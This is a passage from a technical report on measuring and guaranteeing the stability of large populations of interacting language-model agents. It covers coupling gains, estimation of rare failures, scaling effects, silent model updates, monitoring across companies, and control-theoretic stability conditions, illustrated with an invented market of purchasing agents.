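Yang calls agreement that comes from the model an "artifact", though a group that always returns to the correct answer is not malfunctioning. Operators need to know that cutting the links between these agents would not change their conclusion, and that adding more copies would not correct a wrong one. A slope near 1 doesn't prove that agents influenced one another, because agents that ignore one another also keep their average. Researchers also have to check that the opinions moved closer together.

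The coupling gain also predicted group behaviour poorly. Yang had six agents discuss a question in ordinary text, then compared the remaining spread of opinions with both the gain and the pull of a group, which is how far an agent moves towards several others who disagree with it.

| Model | Gain with one neighbour | Pull of a group | Spread of opinions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
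| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |

The models that responded least to a single neighbour formed the groups that agreed. Across 16 models, the pull of a group correlated at −0.70 with the final spread, accounting for about half of the variation. The groups had at most ten agents and talked for only a few rounds.

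DeepSeek had a gain of 0.27 with a single neighbour who wrote out an argument, yet a group hardly moved it. This is a problem for models in which the neighbours' influences add up or average out, including the linear example earlier in this report, because in them an agent that yields to one neighbour must yield at least as much to five who agree. Across 15 language models, the evidence against simple addition is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07). *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), another attempt to measure coupling, suggests that coupling depends only on the text currently in the prompt. Researchers may therefore have to measure the gain again for each kind of interaction, which is easy for opinions on a scale of 0 to 100.

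Most other collective behaviour has no agreed scale. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models or related systems. Only a few defined clear measures, and most described the behaviour their authors found most notable. The paper calls for a definition of emergent behaviour that evidence could prove wrong, and suggests separating cases where agents find an unexpected way to pursue their assigned objective from cases where a new objective appears.

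They also present the opposing view that emergence is something to observe, as biologists observe flocks of birds and ant colonies. Observation may be enough to discover a behaviour. But an operator who wants to know whether a new rule has made collusion less common needs a definition of collusion that makes it possible to count, and more computing power will not provide one.

### Failures too rare to see

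While 300 independent runs without a failure are good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, as explained earlier, 100 such runs still allow a rate of about 3%. In general, *n* runs without a failure leave an upper limit of

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about 3 million clean runs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents took 88 hours to reach their result, so even 100 repeats, one after another, would take a year. A single run with 1,000 well-behaved agents is no substitute. At a correlation of 0.05 it counts as about 20 tests, which leaves a limit of roughly 14% on the error rate per agent.

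Such limits are far too loose for widely used agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

One way to estimate small probabilities is importance sampling. Researchers run an altered model that fails more often, then give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an output *x* under the original model and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, the estimated failure rate is

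(1/*n*) Σ *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), summed over the failures.

For example, if 10 of 100 outputs from the altered model are failures, and each was 1,000 times as likely under that model as under the original, the original model's estimated failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a type of failure that the original produces. Such a failure will usually be missing from the sample, and when it does appear, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

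Large populations make this worse because the agents' weights are multiplied together. If altering each of 1,000 agents gives its weight an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and the weights vary independently, the combined weight has a variance of 1.01<sup>1,000</sup> − 1, or about 21,000. A few runs would then determine the estimate. Researchers could reduce the variance by altering only a few agents, but they might then miss failures that begin among the others.

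Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000 samples. Of its misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The paper tested single models, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for interacting agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by deliberately disturbing a simulation, for example with a malfunctioning agent, instead of running it many times under normal conditions. This can show that a failure is possible, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, finding a failure doesn't tell us how probable it is.

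For failures that do appear in simulation, Reid and colleagues suggest estimating the rate in real use by multiplying the observed rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor when the simulation is a less trustworthy guide to reality. Multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero, so after 100 runs without a failure it would be more cautious to multiply the 3% limit. A factor of 5 would then give 15%. The choice of factor is still a matter of judgement.

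### From hundreds of agents to thousands

Results from small groups may not hold for large ones. Llama agents, for example, reversed their preference in groups of six or more. Flint and colleagues conclude that population size affects the outcome. One reason is that agents in a small group keep meeting the same partners. An agent that has 100 random meetings in a group of 10 meets each of the others about 11 times. In a population of 10,000, it has only a 1% chance of meeting any particular agent, so it can hardly learn from experience whom to trust. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) therefore examines whether the processes that connect agents remain meaningful as populations grow.

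Size can also change the share of harmful agents a population can withstand. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial societies to find the share at which they collapsed. With five language models, this share fell by about half when the society grew from 100 to 1,000 agents, although the number of harmful agents needed still rose about fivefold. The same pattern appeared when simple rules, rather than language models, made every decision. This effect of size may therefore come from the design of the simulated market, and researchers could study it cheaply without language models. In two other kinds of manipulation, the collapse occurred in the same range at 300 and at 1,000 agents.

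Many studies of population size cover too narrow a range of sizes or too few runs. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found no evidence that its results on social norms differed between communities of 12, 16 and 20 agents, but this is weak evidence about communities of 10,000. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) covered a wider range to test the prediction that differences between runs shrink with the square root of population size. If so, the typical gap between two runs should be ten times smaller with 500 agents than with 5. The actual gaps in score were 0.089 with 5 agents, 0.051 with 50 and 0.072 with 500. With only two runs at each size, these figures neither support the prediction nor rule it out.

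Researchers can test part of the effect of size without running a large population. For example, they can show one agent a prompt containing 10,000 invented opinions and see how it responds. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to between a few hundred and a few thousand answers from the real model, so a laptop can simulate a population of any size. The method reproduced the expected trends in most of its tests on eight published simulations, but whether it works depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

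Size is one part of what Reid and colleagues call external validity, or whether findings carry over to other settings. Short runs, simple tools, tidy inputs and unrealistic timing can also mislead. Agents in real use often act whenever they are ready, and a turn-based simulation may never produce the order of events that causes trouble. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers from 2022 to 2025 that modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, although one list of papers on language-model agents had more than 1,400 entries.

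Reid and colleagues also warn about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, counting messages that express agreement would be a poor measure of coordination, since agents can say they agree and then do different things.

One recommendation is to test in stages, from simulation to an isolated copy of the real environment, then a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the operator investigates before going on. An operator could also increase the number of agents in stages, writing down a forecast for 1,000 agents based on tests with 100 and checking it before trying 10,000. These steps can be carried out with enough money, but each supports a forecast only for the next. Pilots can also make a system look better than it will be in full use, because people supervise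 them more closely.

### Models that change during the study

A company can change a model it offers over the internet without changing the model's name or address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes in 29 of them (about 15%). If five models in a mixed population each had a 15% chance of changing in that time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would change would be about 56%.

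Data from before and after an update describe different systems, so an update can spoil a comparison. In the study of cloned agents, the DeepSeek runs with conversation used "deepseek-chat", while the control runs used "deepseek-v4-flash". Zheng and colleagues had no record of the exact versions. Any difference between those runs may therefore come from the model rather than the conversation.

Published safety tests have the same weakness. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model named in a company's documentation may not be the one its customers receive.

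The hourly checks compared the probabilities a model gave to a single token, at a cost of only about 14 cents a year for each service. They can detect a change but not measure its effect on a population of agents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and block the update if the results fall below a set standard. This works only if the old version is still available. Researchers can also alternate between the conditions they are comparing, so that an update affects both.

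Running a downloaded model on one's own computers is a more complete solution, because nobody else can change it there. Using an open model through someone else's service is not enough, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. For closed models, researchers need the company to keep an old version running until the study ends.

### Agents with different owners

A company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that spans many companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "population-scale monitoring gap". Suppose each of 100 companies runs 100 agents, and one agent in every company starts placing the same faulty order. Each company sees an error rate of 1%, which may be normal, and can't tell from its own data that 100 agents across the market are making the same mistake at once.

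More computing power would not help any of these companies, because the evidence each one lacks is in the others' records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends requiring all participants to share incident reports. Otherwise, a company may learn of a failure only when the failure reaches its own systems. But reports come after something has gone wrong, and a company can report only what it has noticed. Regular counts, such as how many agents placed each type of order in the past hour, could reveal a pattern earlier without exposing anyone's messages. Someone would have to collect these counts from every company, including those that would rather not take part.

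Researchers can build a laboratory population of agents that belong to different owners and keep all the records. These experiments can show which counts would reveal a problem, but finding out whether the problem is occurring outside the laboratory requires the companies' own data.

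## What would a stability guarantee require?

A stability guarantee is a proof that a population will stay within stated limits as long as certain assumptions hold. Control engineers have three standard methods for proving this. All three need an upper bound on how strongly the parts of a system respond to one another, and nobody has a reliable way to obtain that bound for a language model.

### A quantity that always falls

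A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. Anyone who knows this can predict where the ball will stop without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function applies the same idea to other systems. It is a continuous quantity *V* that is zero at the fixed point *x*\*, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

*V*(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) < *V*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) whenever *x*<sub>*t*</sub> ≠ *x*\*

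If such a function exists, the system returns to the fixed point after any small enough disturbance.

In the earlier linear example with 5 neighbours, *V* can be the largest deviation of any agent. Each agent keeps half of its own deviation, which is at most 0.5*V*, and adds 0.05 of each neighbour's, which is at most 0.25*V* in total. No agent's next deviation can exceed 0.75*V*, so *V* falls by at least a quarter every round. This holds for any number of agents and any pattern of links, as long as no agent reads more than five others.

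Finding *V* is the hard part, because there is no general recipe. The largest deviation doesn't work for the earlier pair in which agent A adds five times agent B's deviation, since a deviation of 0.01 in B becomes 0.05 in A. But the larger of A's deviation and 20 times B's deviation does work, because it falls by at least a quarter every round. Failing to find a Lyapunov function therefore doesn't show that the system is unstable.

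### Disturbances that never stop

A Lyapunov function of this kind deals with a single disturbance followed by calm, whereas agents keep making new mistakes. Input-to-state stability covers that case. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, define it by a limit with two parts:

|*x*(*t*)| ≤ *F*(|*x*(0)|, *t*) + *G*(*D*)

*F* depends on the starting deviation and shrinks to zero over time. *G* depends on *D*, the size of the largest disturbance at any time, and is zero when there is no disturbance.

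Suppose a deviation shrinks to 0.75 of its size every round, while new errors add at most 0.01 to it. In the long run, the deviation is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.75) = 0.04, or four times the largest error. If it shrinks only to 0.95 of its size, the limit is 20 times the largest error. A stable population can therefore still greatly magnify everyday errors.

*Scalable Practical Synchronization of Heterogeneous Linear Systems* (2026) notes that a linear system that recovers from one disturbance also stays bounded under continuing ones. A nonlinear system may not. For example, consider a population in which every agent starts at "no" and, each round, asks three others and adopts their majority answer. If errors push an extra 9% of the agents to "yes" every round, most agents keep answering "no". At 10%, the population passes the tipping point and switches to "yes".

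### The small-gain condition

Dashkovskiy and colleagues note that a chain of input-to-state stable systems is always input-to-state stable. A loop of such systems may not be, because each system's output feeds back into it, and the small-gain condition deals with this case.

Suppose that two agents respond to each other. Agent 1 has a gain of 0.8, so if agent 2's deviation never exceeds 1, it can hold agent 1's deviation at no more than 0.8 in the long run. Agent 2 has a gain of 1.1. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the largest long-run deviations, and let outside disturbances add at most *d* to agent 1's deviation. Then

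*s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.8 *s*<sub>2</sub> + *d* and *s*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1.1 *s*<sub>1</sub>.

Substituting one into the other gives *s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.88 *s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*, so

*s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *d*/0.12, or about 8.3*d*.

The loop is stable even though agent 2 amplifies what it receives, because the product of the gains, 0.88, is below 1.

If agent 1's gain rises to 1.0, the product is 1.1 and the inequality becomes *s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1.1 *s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*. Every positive *s*<sub>1</sub> satisfies this, so the inequality no longer limits *s*<sub>1</sub> and the guarantee no longer holds.

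The loop may still be stable, because a gain measures only the size of a response, not its direction. Suppose that in each round, each agent keeps half of its own deviation, agent 1 adds 0.5 of agent 2's, and agent 2 adds 0.55 of agent 1's. The gains are 1.0 and 1.1, and a deviation eventually grows by about 2.4% a round. If agent 2 subtracts 0.55 instead, the gains are the same size, but deviations shrink by about 28% a round.

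Dashkovskiy and colleagues extended the condition to any number of systems. Roughly, the agents must not be able to sustain any set of deviations among themselves. When every gain is a fixed number, this means that the spectral radius of the table of gains (the size of its largest eigenvalue) must be below 1. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows how to combine the parts' Lyapunov functions into one for the whole network by weighting them and taking the largest, as in the example of A and B.

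A large population is not an obstacle in itself. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) reviews versions of the condition that hold even for infinite networks. But the table of gains for 10,000 agents has almost 100 million entries. A simpler and stricter check is whether the gains acting on each agent add up to less than 1.

Researchers have begun to apply such conditions to language models. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that errors in the modules of an agent system stay bounded if the spectral radius is below 1 and can grow without bound if an eigenvalue is larger than 1. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar threshold for errors that spread between agents. Its numbers come from fitting a model to observed spread, so they describe typical behaviour rather than upper bounds.

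### A proof for one adaptive agent

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, which Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu published in March 2026, contains a proof for an AI agent that helps to control a machine such as a vehicle. The agent may adjust the controller, switch to another one, call tools, rearrange its own workflow and revise its goals. Each of these can be harmless at a moderate rate, but they all draw on the same safety margin. The machine returns to its target state if

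*r* > *A* + *G* + *D* + ln *ν*<sub>1</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub> + ln *ν*<sub>2</sub>/*T*<sub>2</sub>.

Here *r* is the rate at which a Lyapunov function falls while the agent changes nothing. *A* and *G* are the destabilizing effects of adjusting the controller and revising goals. Each is the maximum speed of the change multiplied by the system's sensitivity to it. *D* is the destabilizing effect of delay, which includes the time the agent spends reasoning and waiting for tools. Each controller switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to *ν*<sub>1</sub>, and *T*<sub>1</sub> is the average time between switches. *ν*<sub>2</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the corresponding quantities for workflow changes.

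Eslami and Yu simulated a simple machine with two controllers, each stable when used alone. A slow agent switched between them every 4 seconds on average, with a delay of 0.03 seconds, and a fast agent switched every 0.4 seconds on average, with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate of decay | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adjusting the controller | 0.120 | 2.800 |
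| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining margin | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The machine settled with the slow agent and went out of control with the fast one.

The condition is conservative because it adds up the worst cases as if they all happened at once. Using it also requires knowing its constants. For this machine, the formula requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches when there is no adjustment or delay. Eslami and Yu put the threshold in their simulation at about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. If the higher figure is right, the machine was unstable at some switching speeds where the formula guarantees stability, and their estimated constants were not true bounds.

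The proof covers only one agent. If two agents shared the margin of 0.217, each could decide that a change using 0.15 of it was safe, and together the changes would exceed the margin. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but leave both to future work. Their equations include messages from people or other agents, and a term for misunderstanding those messages. Eslami and Yu set the misunderstanding term to zero, which leaves out one of the main sources of trouble in a population that communicates in ordinary language.

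### A language model above a conventional controller

*Large Language Models in the Loop*, the September 2026 survey by Haiping Du and Linping Chan, proposes leaving fast decisions to a conventional controller that engineers have already proved stable. The language model chooses the controller's goals and settings every few seconds or minutes. For example, a model might choose a greenhouse's target temperature while an ordinary controller runs the heating. If the target is never more than 2 degrees off, the temperature can't stray much further than that.

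In the equations, the model's setting is the ideal setting plus an error *δ*. If the controller's commands change by at most *L* per unit of change in the setting, the error changes the commands by at most *L*|*δ*|. Input-to-state stability then limits the effect on the state.

Du and Chan call this a "design template, not a theorem", because it works only if the error has a known limit. They concede that no such limit is available in general. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its error rate can't be inferred from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. They consider this the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

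The template would allow a limit that holds with high probability, but this is a weak guarantee for a large population. If each decision independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 decisions exceeds it is about 63%.

Many populations of agents also have no conventional controller beneath them. Du and Chan found that almost nobody had certified the group behaviour of multi-agent systems. The exceptions that came closest to a guarantee were drone swarms in which a language model proposes a flight path and separate software corrects it to prevent collisions.

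### Why the bounds are hard to obtain

An engineer can measure a thermostat's gain, the ratio of its response to a change in temperature, by testing smaller and smaller changes until the ratio settles. Text doesn't allow this, because the smallest possible change to a message is one token, and one token can turn an order for 100 boxes into an order for 1,000. An upper limit on an agent's gain would have to cover the worst such jump in any text the agent might read. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of an error in a text, and Du and Chan list no work that provides one.

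Memory also changes the gain. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested what small language models do after a tool call fails and the failed call stays in the transcript with its error message. All six models became more likely to repeat the call exactly. When the models always chose the most probable token, they repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of the items, although they had never written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call from the transcript. A gain measured when an agent starts may therefore be wrong later in its run.

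Group size can reverse the effect of communication. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, communication made agents more alike in groups of five but less alike in groups of three.

One response is to measure the gains anyway. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into workflows of several agents and recorded how each agent's output changed. It then combined these measurements to predict how strongly an error would affect the final output. Across three models and six kinds of workflow, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Such a ranking helps find the weakest design, but it doesn't limit the size of an error, and the paper states that its measurements are not certified bounds. The workflows also end after a fixed number of steps, so an error can't circulate forever.

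Another response is to assume the bound. *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) assumes that each step multiplies an agent's existing error by a factor below 1, and from this proves that feedback limits the accumulated error. The algebra is correct, but an operator would need to check that the factor is below 1.

Engineers can prove much more when they know every agent's equations. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) considers several controllers that plan ahead by predicting what the others will do, but are each mistaken about the others' goals. It gives a single matrix condition under which the whole group is provably stable despite these mistakes, and demonstrates it on a simulated market with two firms. A similar proof for language models would need a reliable description of how each agent responds, which we don't have.

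### What a guarantee would have to specify

For an open-ended population, a guarantee would need seven things:

1. A state: the quantities that must stay within limits, and a way to measure how far they have strayed.
2. A class of perturbations: the kinds of disturbance it covers, how large they may be and how long they may last.
3. A time horizon: how long the guarantee lasts.
4. Rules for entry and exit: how many agents may join or leave at a time, and in what condition newcomers arrive.
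5. Verified bounds: limits on the agents' responses that someone has checked or can enforce.
6. A margin for model updates: room for the responses to change when a company replaces a model.
7. A monitor: a measurement that reveals when an assumption has failed, and a plan for what to do then.

A stability guarantee has to name the disturbances it covers, because a design that copes well with one kind can do badly with another. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had agents update a small record over 12 steps. In a chain, each agent passed the record to the next. In a star, four agents made proposals at every step and a judge combined them. After a single change to the input, the final value moved by 238 in the chain and 444 in the star. But the agents' own errors along the way added up to 2,094 in the chain and only 1,184 in the star, because the judge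 averaged out some of the mistakes. Parks and Alharthi tested only three layouts, with one small model.

Entry and exit require a different idea of stability. A population that agents keep joining and leaving never settles into one state, as *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) points out, and according to *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), arrivals and departures matter more as a system grows. Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, therefore prove that a population stays within a certain distance of a moving target. They require four things:

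- With a fixed membership, each round multiplies the gap between any two states by at most *c*, which is below 1.
- The target moves by at most *B* in a round.
- Newcomers add at most *H* to the distance.
- The population never shrinks in one round to less than *b*² of its size, where *b* is greater than *c*.

A population that starts close to the target then stays within about

*R* = (*B* + *H*) / (1 − *c*/*b*).

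Their agents are single numbers, so the theorem applies to language models only if an analyst can summarise each agent in that way.

A margin for updates has to allow for changes to an agent's model and to its harness, the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that an agent's response to unexpected events depends on its harness and does not improve with a better model. A company could therefore invalidate the bounds by rewriting its harness, even if it kept the same model.

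### An invented market of 2,000 purchasing agents

In a hypothetical market, two thousand AI agents each buy supplies for a different company, and all the companies need the same amount. Every agent places one order an hour. When others order more than usual, an agent also orders more in case supplies run out. The market's operator wants to promise suppliers that total orders will stay within 10% of what the companies need.

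| Requirement | In the invented market |
|---|---|
| State | How far each agent's order is above or below its company's need, in percentage points |
| Perturbations | Ordinary news, which adds at most 1 point to an agent's deviation each hour |
| Time horizon | 30 days |
| Entry and exit | At most 1% of agents are new in any hour, and their first orders are within 50 points of the need; the number of agents falls by at most 2% an hour |
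| Verified bounds | An agent keeps at most 0.5 of its own deviation and adds at most 0.25 of the average deviation |
| Margin for updates | 0.05 more of the average deviation |
| Monitor | An hourly check of the average deviation |

The average here ignores the direction of each deviation, so high and low orders don't cancel. With the margin included, the agents that stay carry over at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of the previous average. The same total may be spread over 2% fewer agents, which raises this to 0.8/0.98. News adds at most 1 point and newcomers at most 1% of 50, or 0.5 points. If *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average deviation in hour *t*, then

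*a*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ≤ (0.8/0.98) *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + 1.5.

An average that starts below 1.5/(1 − 0.8/0.98), or about 8.2 points, stays below it, so the operator can make the promise.

The limit depends strongly on how distance is measured. Franceschelli and Frasca use the root-mean-square deviation, which gives a few very inaccurate newcomers a lot of weight, and their formula puts the limit at 31 points for the same market. They mention that distance can be measured in other ways.

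The limit is also sensitive to how strongly the agents follow one another. Without the margin for updates, it would be 6.4 points. If an update raised the weight on the average deviation to 0.45, the limit would be 49 points, and at 0.48 or above there would be no limit. Yang measured gains of 0.15 to 0.43 for opinions. If those gains applied to orders, the limit would be between about 4 and 29 points.

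A shorter time horizon can make up for a lack of stability. With a weight of 0.55, the average could grow without limit, but if it started from zero, it couldn't exceed 11 points in the first six hours. Resetting the market every six hours could therefore provide almost the same guarantee. After three days without a reset, the upper bound would be about 3,000 points.

The monitor can detect a failed assumption before the guaranteed limit is exceeded. If the average is 6 points in one hour, it can't be more than 6.4 in the next hour unless an assumption has failed. A reading of 7 would be a reason to pause trading, even though it is below the limit of 8.2. Eslami and Yu's margin could also give early warning, since in their simulation it was negative before the machine had visibly gone out of control. But normal readings don't prove that every assumption holds, because some may not have been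 tested yet.

The bounds on the agents' responses are the weakest part. The agents make 1.44 million decisions in 30 days, so if one decision in 10,000 broke the bounds, there would be 144 violations. One agent that ordered 1,000 boxes instead of 100 would raise the average by only 0.45 points, but if 100 copies of the same model misread the same message in the same hour and all made that error, they would raise it by 45 points.

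### Proofs, statistics and limits on actions

Instead of relying on a proof, the operator could simulate the market many times, as described earlier, and count the runs in which total orders stray too far. This requires no bound on any agent's response, but it covers only the kinds of news and newcomers included in the simulations, and the operator has to start again after an important update.

Another statistical method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to decide when a model is too uncertain to act alone. Du and Chan consider it the most direct way to get the bounds their template needs. It can ensure that, say, 95% of decisions are correct, if new cases resemble the old ones. In a market of 2,000 agents that each make about one decision an hour, that would still allow about 100 wrong decisions an hour.

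An observed rate of stability can also be too low to rely on. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves that agents form stable groups under certain conditions, meaning no agent would do better by moving to another group. In the paper's experiments with older models, the groups were stable in 73.2% of cases with the best prompting method and 41.8% with standard prompts.

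Limits on actions require much less knowledge. The marketplace could keep every order within 10% of the company's need, and total orders would then stay within 10% of total need whatever the agents did. But orders could still swing from 10% too low to 10% too high every hour, and a company that suddenly needed twice as much couldn't buy it.

In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) prove that connected systems stay inside a permitted region, but not that they settle down. This guarantee falls between a hard limit and a full stability proof. Their small-gain condition has to hold only near the edge of the region, so the systems may respond strongly to one another elsewhere. They apply the result to agents that have to avoid obstacles. Like other small-gain results, it requires known gains, though over a smaller range.

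The operator of the invented market could also supply the missing bounds by limiting actions. The marketplace would trim each order so that its deviation never exceeded half of the agent's previous deviation, plus 0.3 of the average, plus 1 point for news. The inequality above would then hold for any model, so the operator could replace the models without repeating the proof. This is Du and Chan's arrangement with the marketplace software as the conventional layer. However, the software would need accurate figures for each company's needs. If agents overstated those needs, orders could stay within 8.2 points of the stated amounts while the companies bought far more than they could use.
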